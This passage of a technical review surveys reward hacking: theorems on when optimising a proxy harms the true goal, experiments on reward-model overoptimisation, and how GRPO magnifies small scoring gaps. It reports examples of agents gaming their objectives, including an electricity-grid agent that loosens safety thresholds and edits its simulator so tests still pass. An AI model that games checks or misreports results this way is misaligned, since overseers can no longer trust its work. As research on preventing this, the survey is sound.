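- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy leads to a state worse than the present one. In the example, starting with 3 units of each feature satisfies Actual Balance, but starting with 2 does not. Rescaling utility does not affect either condition, as long as the order of states stays the same.

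Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The condition is that losing all of a feature would make things worse, and by the earlier theorem the robot will remove all of it. The condition is still useful because it gives designers a question they can try to answer without a formula for the goal. In Neth's example of a university department that counts publications, the department should not maximise the count if no number of papers could make up for a complete loss of significance. However, the result does not establish how soon maximising the count would do harm, so the count might be a good guide for years.

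One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to require the robot to leave the omitted features as they are. Optimising a proxy that matches the goal on the remaining features can then only lead to real gains. But the list of omitted features is presumably long, and the designer may not know what is on it.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. With 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, the world uses all 20 units of resources, and a small amount of resources produces four times as much happiness as beauty. A proxy of happiness alone therefore raises utility until the two features are equal. The human should then stop the robot or give it another proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the human to keep up. Neth replies that the human would have to measure every feature,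 but people use proxies because they cannot do this. A less demanding rule is to stop when things get worse, though the human must still notice that they have.

### Divided effort

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that people with several tasks shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply their model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent acts as if it maximised a mixture of the evaluation (weight λ) and the designer's goal (weight 1 − λ). Wang and Huang prove that for any λ between 0 and 1, every quality outside the evaluation receives less effort than the designer would want, as long as the best division gives every quality some effort.

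For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and 100 units of effort are available. The evaluation covers only the first quality.

| Weight on the evaluation, λ | Effort on the first quality | Effort on the second | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

The loss here is relative to the best division of effort, not to the starting point. Doubling the budget raises both qualities for each λ in the table, so a more capable agent produces better work. This agent can neglect a quality but, unlike the robot that sacrifices beauty, it cannot use up what already exists.

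Wang and Huang also argue that the problem worsens as agents acquire more tools, because each pair of tools can interact and each interaction needs checking. If every pair matters, there are 55 things to check with 10 tools, counting the tools themselves, and 5,050 with 100. An evaluation that covers five things per tool would then cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This count treats all interactions as equally important. If a few matter far more than the rest, low coverage may do little harm.

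A single overall score misdirects effort when it omits a quality or gives it the wrong weight. They consider a single score the worst case because it reports one number about many qualities, but the number of outputs is not what matters. If the evaluation in the example reported the sum of the two qualities, it would still be a single number, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort evenly.

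### Where the path turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why optimising a proxy often improves results on the goal at first and then worsens them. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never acts at random.

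A policy's expected reward is the sum of how often it takes each action, multiplied by the reward for that action. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies along which expected reward rises steadily. The angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's measures how much they disagree. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises expected reward under the goal.

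The optimiser moves in a straight line until it meets a face of the polytope. It then slides along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the goal. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the starting policy is at (0, 0), the proxy is x and the goal is x + 2y, so the angle between them is 63 degrees. Suppose also that x + y cannot exceed 3 and y cannot fall below −2.

| Point on the path | Proxy | Goal |
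|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0), where the path meets the face | 3 | 3 |
| (5, −2), the highest proxy score | 5 | 1 |

If the face is tilted the other way, so that x − y cannot exceed 3 and y cannot exceed 2, the optimiser slides to (5, 2) instead and the goal rises to 9. Neither the proxy nor the goal differs between the two cases, so the outcome also depends on the limits of the environment. The robot in Neth's example similarly uses up the spare resources and then moves along the resource limit.

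Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy makes the goal fall in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the goal. In 19.3% of the experiments, the goal rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. The fall was less likely when the angle between proxy and goal was smaller, and less severe when the agent gave little weight to the future. The 19.3% includes any fall, however slight, and depends on how they generated the reward functions, so it is not an estimate of how often carefully designed proxies fail.

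They also derived a rule for when to stop. A designer may not know the goal's direction, but may be confident that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy's. If the optimiser is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction and φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, the true goal could be falling. The designer can measure the proxy's gain per unit of distance, which is proportional to cos φ, so the rule is to stop when this gain drops below sin θ times its largest possible value.

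In the example, sin 63° is 0.89. At the face, the gain drops from 1 to 0.71, so the rule stops the optimiser at (3, 0), where the goal is highest. But it also stops there when the face tilts the other way, and the designer gives up 6 units. In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also offers no guarantee if the designer underestimates the angle.

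### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

One could ask for a proxy that never needs a stopping rule. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward ever lowers the expected true reward. They prove that when the optimiser can choose among all policies, including those that act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the goal does or give every policy the same score. (The exception is a goal that is itself indifferent between all policies.)

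A policy in the interior of the polytope can be shifted slightly in any direction, so if two reward functions point in different directions, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only those that rarely act at random, does not prevent this, because small shifts in every direction are still possible within those sets.

Even a rounded version of the goal is usually hackable. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 6 and 10, and the proxy gives a pass to anything above 5. It never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. But a policy that always achieves 6 passes every time, whereas one that achieves 10 with a probability of 90% and otherwise 0 passes only 90% of the time. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second is worth 9 on average. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a step function in place of a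 bell-shaped reward. The loss in this example is 3, within the limit of 5 from the rounding argument for two bands of width 5, so a hackable proxy can still lead to only a small loss.

Unhackable proxies are easier to find if the optimiser chooses from a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the goal without scoring them all the same. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the three rooms are equally valuable, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

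Too little detail can have the same effect. Counting clean rooms is an unhackable proxy if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the count ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen. A robot with time for all three rooms would still clean them all under this proxy, so the wrong ranking would do no harm.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It covers both bad behaviour that the proxy rewards and good behaviour that it undervalues, although an optimiser is unlikely to come across such good behaviour. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. A proxy that correlates with the goal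 is hackable only if maximising it gives a worse result than a chosen reference policy. Under this definition, the pass/fail proxy is hackable only if the reference policy averages more than 6.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make a more pessimistic argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about the true goal an objective must contain to be safe if a designer fixes it before the agent learns what it can achieve. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the value of maximising an arbitrary objective and the value of the best policy someone could choose without any information. For example, a humanoid robot with a random policy falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective might rearrange the world.

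Their toy case works as follows:

1. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Each has the same small chance of being safe, independently of the others.
2. Chance divides the outcomes into L groups of equal probability. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designer does not know which.
3. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score, so the designer needs a proxy whose first choice is probably safe in every group.
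4. Information about one group reveals nothing about another, so the designer has to pay for each group separately.

If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a 90% chance of a safe result, the price per group is the KL divergence between those two chances:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits.

The general theorem has the same form. The designer needs at least 1/p times a KL divergence of this kind, where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most reachable outcome if it tried. If p is one in a million, the toy case requires 5.5 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, which is roughly the text of a novel.

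According to the paper, the numbers would probably be far larger in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of alternative outcomes. This result does not depend on a continuous scale, since the true goal in the toy case has only two levels.

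### How far independence carries the conclusion

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, but people's preferences are not independent in this way. Someone who objects to one blackout will object to others, and a reward model trained on some examples can recognise similar ones.

The paper acknowledges this and proves a second version of the theorem in which outcomes fall into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching the most reachable cell.

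This can change the answer greatly, because an agent reaches a cell by reaching any outcome in it. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, and the agent has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being able to reach each one. It can then reach the cell 63% of the time. If no other cell is easier to reach, the multiplier 1/p falls from 1,000 to 1.6. The paper keeps the multiplier high for the software agent by assuming that all the outcomes in a cell are reachable in exactly the same circumstances. That is plausible for nearly identical outcomes, but not for a cell as broad as "the electricity grid keeps running".

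A single cell that the agent can almost always reach brings the multiplier down to about 1. Leaving the grid under its present human management may be such a cell, and the paper says that an agent which does nothing preserves the present value. At that multiplier, the toy formula requires only 5.5 bits if 1% of cells are safe, and only about 900 bits even if just one cell in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is safe.

The theorem also assumes that whether the agent can reach an outcome is unrelated to whether the outcome is good. The present state of the world is probably an exception, because it is easy to preserve and people have worked hard to make it tolerable.

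Without the strong independence assumptions, the theorem no longer shows that a safe objective requires an impractical amount of information. A low bound does not prove that a safe objective is easy to write, however, and an objective that rewards doing nothing is useless. The remaining worry about omissions is less precise. In one of the paper's examples, an agent managing an electricity grid has an objective based on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could fix either problem after thinking of it, but would have to think of many others too.

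### Why a little pressure can help

The same paper's Goldilocks' Law is more encouraging. It shows that a constrained agent can benefit from a proxy with very little information about the goal. The proof constructs such a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number and adding random noise, so a smaller number leaves less information in the proxy. The agent starts with an even mixture of the best policies that someone could choose without information, then optimises the proxy with a penalty on the KL divergence from that mixture. As pressure increases from zero, the true reward at first rises at a rate proportional to its variance across the policies in the mixture. A little pressure therefore helps, as long as some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others.

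The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but the one a designer actually uses may not be suitable. Unlike the noise in the proof, the error from omitting a feature is not independent of the true reward. If Neth's robot starts with 3.58 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, it has no spare resources, and its first step towards more happiness lowers utility.

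## Experiments that increase optimisation pressure

The theory does not predict how soon a real proxy starts to do harm. To find out, researchers raise the optimisation pressure step by step and measure the goal at each step. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step, so most experiments on chatbots use a stand-in for the goal, usually a large reward model.

### A model in place of the goal

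In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced the design that later experiments followed. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the goal. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs and optimised a language model against each proxy. They did not use the gold model in the optimisation, so its scores measured how optimising the proxy affected the goal.

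One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows what a small proxy chooses as the number of candidates increases.

| Candidates | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

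The right answer had the highest proxy score among ten candidates but not among 100. Results for a single question are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

### The shape of the curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score, measured from its starting level, follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

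R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

The peak of the best-of-n curve is where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. This gives

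d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²), R = α²/(4β).

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats.

| Candidates, n | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 candidates is hardly better than choosing from 64. The gold score would not fall back to its starting level until the KL divergence reached 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion candidates. A better proxy with half the β would double the peak gain in gold score and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

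The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and then declines more gently than the best-of-n curve, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula cannot be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

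The same curve appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the goal and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

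### Better proxies and larger policies

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies produced higher peak gold scores, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

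All these proxies gave continuous scores, but the damage changed with the proxy's size and training data. The proxy's error must therefore account for much of the damage.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later experiments on other tasks found that larger policies sometimes exploit a proxy sooner.

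In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty ended the optimisation earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

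√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and M sets the limit, so more data does not help much when K is small, and more optimisation does not help much when M is small.

Their mathematical model treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability p. A policy sees the results of the M comparisons and then chooses among the relevant responses. Its average gain over the starting policy, Δ, can be no more than

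σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain twice, once through K and once through M.

1. A general inequality says that the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus ln E[e^f], with the last average taken under the old policy. Let f be t times a response's reward above the mean, for any positive t. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so ln E[e^f] is at most t²σ²/2.
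2. It follows that tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).
3. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so it can expect only an average reward from one.
4. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of the best response among those 2pM. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average, which gives the limit in M.

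Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair in a group of about √(2M) responses achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of this bound when M and K are large. These comparisons reveal the best response in the group.

They advise increasing K in step with log(pM), because a larger budget risks overoptimisation. The fall in gold reward that overoptimisation causes is not part of the theorem. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy with a higher average proxy score also has a higher average gold reward. The formula describes how high gold reward can peak, and the decline after the peak comes from proxies that are less well calibrated than the one in the proof.

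To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They calculated the average gold score of the chosen responses for each number of responses compared, and recorded the highest average for each proxy.

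For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a + b√(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The first formula still fit well when noise changed a third of the labels, and when an idealised form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n. Across the settings, it accounted for between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

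These results rule out rapid growth with M but provide little evidence on whether the growth follows the square root of log M. A curve in log M without the root accounted for 99.0% of the variation in the first case and fitted slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and its square root is almost a straight line over so short a range. The square root does fit better for the larger proxies in most settings. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the proxies with more data were trained on more varied questions too.

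If the formula holds and K is large enough not to matter, we can calculate the effect of using ten times as much data. The table assumes that p is 1 and that the gain is proportional to √(ln M).

| Comparisons | √(ln M) before | √(ln M) after | Increase in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | 2.53 | 2.95 | 17% |
| 30,000 to 300,000 | 3.21 | 3.55 | 11% |
| 300,000 to 3 million | 3.55 | 3.86 | 9% |

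Doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Ten times as much data supports a KL budget only 2.3 nats larger, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly on a fixed test set. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, but training depends on those gaps. A reward model that ranked every response correctly but scored them all between 0.500 and 0.501 would give training almost no signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models at those levels such that training with the first improves the true reward much more slowly than training with the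 second, even when the first is more accurate. The theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

Accuracy can also mislead when no scores are involved. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that read two short stories and write which one is better. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first, and "Answer-Only" judges gave only a verdict. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for. It labelled pairs of human-written stories, and Raychev and colleagues trained judges of five sizes on these labels. In policy training, the language model wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and the training made the model more likely to write stories like it.

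On the fixed test set, Thinking judges were more accurate than Answer-Only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which means the gold model would prefer the Answer-Only policy's story about 67% of the time. In five of the eight settings, the lead exceeded the sampling uncertainty in the comparisons, although Raychev and colleagues did not measure variation between repeated training runs.

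One policy, trained by a Thinking judge of its own size, shows the proxy and the gold model parting.

| Training step | Rating by its own judge | Rating by the gold model |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1,808 | 803 |
| 460 | 1,972 | 501 |

The gold model would rate the earlier version higher about 85% of the time. Part of the final drop may be noise, since the gold rating was still 577 ten steps before the end. Across the eight settings, policies trained with Thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with Answer-Only judges.

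More training could also make a Thinking judge worse at training a policy. One judge trained a better policy when saved after 250 steps, with 79.2% accuracy, than after 300 steps, with 82.3%. A possible reason is that the test set contained human-written stories, whereas policy training used stories from a model that kept changing. Judges with the same accuracy on human-written stories can make very different mistakes on the model's stories.

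The reversal could come from the judges' training method rather than their reasoning, because Raychev and colleagues trained the Answer-Only judges on the correct verdicts and the Thinking judges by reinforcement learning. The gold model was also an Answer-Only judge and may have shared the other Answer-Only judges' preferences. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the Answer-Only policy's story 42 times, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage.

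The experiment bears on the role of the scale because the policy overoptimised even though each verdict had only two possible values. Unlike a pass mark, however, a comparison always leaves an incentive to improve, because there is always a better story to write.

Harder optimisation did not always give worse results. With an Answer-Only judge, Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of the term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The weakest, which constrained the policy least, produced the highest gold rating.

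### Correcting the proxy during training

A developer who sees performance on the goal start to fall can stop, collect fresh judgements, update the reward model and continue optimising. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that doing this over k rounds raises the final gold score by β·d·ln k, if each round covers an equal share of the distance d and each new reward model is as good for its starting point as the first was.

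Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this with a strong language model in place of a human expert. One task was to write short stories and the other to plan experiments in AI alignment research. The proxy was the same model as the policy, with instructions for grading. Training against it raised the expert's score at first, then lowered it within a few hundred steps. At its best, it achieved 8% of the possible improvement in the stories and 39% in the research plans. (The possible improvement is what training directly on the expert's scores achieved.)

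Rewriting the grading instructions between rounds helped little after the first update. Once the policy had exploited the proxy, new instructions generally could not restore the proxy's initial agreement with the expert, so the assumption behind the formula failed. Retraining the proxy on the expert's written feedback and scores worked much better, and with enough feedback it achieved the full improvement in both tasks.

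For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the same amount of data but with only the expert's numerical scores. The policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Both proxies gave the policy a numerical reward, so that does not explain the difference. Training on the feedback probably gave the other proxy more information about why a story was good. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with the same data differed noticeably.

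### Abrupt drops

Averages over many prompts tend to change smoothly, but a single agent can switch to a different strategy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents nine faulty proxies in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They wrote the true objectives themselves, so they needed no gold model. They increased optimisation pressure by making the agents more capable, mostly by using larger neural networks.

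The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then kept their speed, which raised the average, but the stopped car made no progress on its journey.

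A developer who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing an agent's actions with a trusted agent's. On at least one task, each detector did little better than chance or worse than chance.

In the fifth case, diabetes treatment, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the stated goal was the total cost of care. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Whether this result is worse depends on what one counts as the goal, and many patients would call it an improvement.

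Pan and colleagues also varied the granularity of the agent's actions. In the traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. The added precision did harm by giving the agent more ways to act, since the precision of the reward did not change.

### Correlation as a warning sign

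A developer could watch the correlation between proxy and goal during training. There is a reason to expect this to work. Suppose each training step raises the probability of a response in proportion to how far its proxy score is above average, with a small constant η. The average goal value then changes by

η × cov(M, G),

where M is the proxy score and G the goal. A positive correlation should mean that the next small step helps.

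Ye and Benton found that the correlation between proxy and goal fell during training, and fell faster with proxies that were easier to exploit. In some later rounds, however, the correlation was positive while the expert's score declined. Pan and colleagues likewise found that proxy and goal were positively correlated in most of the cases where optimising the proxy did harm. The formula assumes that training adjusts each response separately, but in a neural network, an adjustment that favours one response also changes many others.

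In another experiment, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward was close to zero throughout. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes/no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The true reward, which came from an answer key instead of a gold model, was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. During training, the average proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

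| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped giving answers. It gave only about 35, of which 65.7% were correct. Sahoo and Shenk limited responses to 256 tokens and asked for the answer at the end. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, so the responses grew until there was often no room left for an answer. Sahoo and Shenk say a higher limit would show whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. The collapse is therefore poor evidence about legal reasoning. It also differs from most cases of Goodhart's law because the proxy had little connection with correct answers from the start.

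### What a gold model cannot reveal

A gold reward model also makes errors, so its score is G + e, where G is what people want and e is the error. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels tends to copy that error, so its score is roughly G + e + u, where u is the error it adds. The experiment compares the two scores, so it detects only u.

Suppose both the proxy and the gold model overrate confident answers. As a policy learns to sound more confident, both scores rise, and the experiment records an improvement even if the answers become less accurate. The real decline may therefore begin before the measured peak. If the proxy reproduced the gold model perfectly, the experiment would never show overoptimisation. Using a gold model from a different family does not remove this problem, because the proxy still learns from the gold model's labels.

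Such errors are easy to find. In the riddle, the gold model gave "a pothole" a higher score than "a sponge". In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only policy at its peak began with the same line. Each story might have been good on its own, but a gold model that is given one pair at a time cannot detect the repetition.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Their example of such a mismatch is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Replacing the gold model with human judges would remove the model's errors but not the judges' own.

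## Reward models that score equally good answers differently

The request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several equally correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles events. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two popular reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, to score eight possible answers. Seven are listed below. Each reward model has its own scale, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

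| Answer | Result in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Won men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Won women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Won women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Won men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Won men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | Did not win | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | Did not win | −21.9 | 0.031 |

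Viswanathan and colleagues use the term oversensitivity for a reward model's tendency to give equally good responses different scores. Skywork V1, for example, scores the answers Strýcová and Hsieh 6.5 points apart, although the two won the same title as partners. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this gap, though it would detect the model's mistake of scoring Farah, a champion, below Sock.

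They measure the two faults separately, counting any gap in score smaller than a tolerance ε as a tie. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response outscores a worse one by more than ε. Specificity, the complement of oversensitivity, is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. The eight answers (the eighth is Simona Halep, the women's singles champion) form 12 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and 16 pairs in which both are equally right or equally wrong. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM separates seven of the 12 pairs and ties only three of the 16.

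### How training magnifies a small gap

A gap of a hundredth of a point looks harmless, but some training algorithms enlarge it. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draws several responses to the same prompt and standardises their scores within the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of two, scores of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 0.80 and 0.81 have a mean of 0.805 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. If the scores are exactly equal, their variance is zero, and *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that the group then provides no useful advantage.

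A small gap between good responses matters much less when the group also contains a bad one. With scores of 0, 0.80 and 0.81, the advantages are −1.41, 0.69 and 0.72, so training reinforces the two good responses almost equally. Tiny gaps dominate only when all the responses in a group are about equally good. That happens more often as a policy improves, so oversensitivity may do most of its harm late in training.

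Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute failures in training image generators to this effect. They show that the size of an update is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. In their experiments, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another. Replacing each image's score with its win rate, the share of comparisons it won against the rest of its group, greatly reduced the problem. A likely reason is that the comparisons had less systematic error than the scores. Smaller advantages cannot explain the improvement, because if a judge always picks a winner and ranks consistently, even equally good images get win rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and standardisation again produces full-sized advantages.

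Developers can also skip dividing by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.80 and 0.81 then give advantages of −0.005 and +0.005, a hundredth of what 0 and 1 would give. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this change raised a chatbot's win rate on one test from 48.7% to 52.6% when the scores came from a reward model. It made little difference for mathematics problems scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a benefit. With standardisation, halving the variance of the rewards doubles the minimum error in an update if the noise stays the same.

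Some of the harm from fine scores therefore comes from the algorithm, and developers can reduce that part without changing the scale. They cannot remove all the harm this way, because if a reward model always scores one style slightly higher, small updates toward that style still add up over many training steps.

### When a threshold beats a continuous score

Viswanathan and colleagues analyse a simple case in which quality comes in whole levels. The reward is the quality plus an error that is equally likely to take any value between −½ and ½ of a level. The error is fixed for each response, so a policy can learn to exploit it. Because the error never exceeds half a level in either direction, a better response always scores higher than a worse one, and the reward model would score perfectly on an ordinary accuracy test.

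Let x and y be the errors of two responses. The pair (x, y) is a random point in a square with sides of length 1, and the two measures are areas in that square.

1. If the first response is one level better, it leads by 1 + x − y. The lead is smaller than ε in one corner of the square, a triangle with two sides of length ε and an area of ε²/2. Discriminative ability is therefore 1 − ε²/2.
2. If the responses are equally good, their scores differ by more than ε in two opposite corners. These triangles have sides of length 1 − ε and a total area of (1 − ε)², so specificity is 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).
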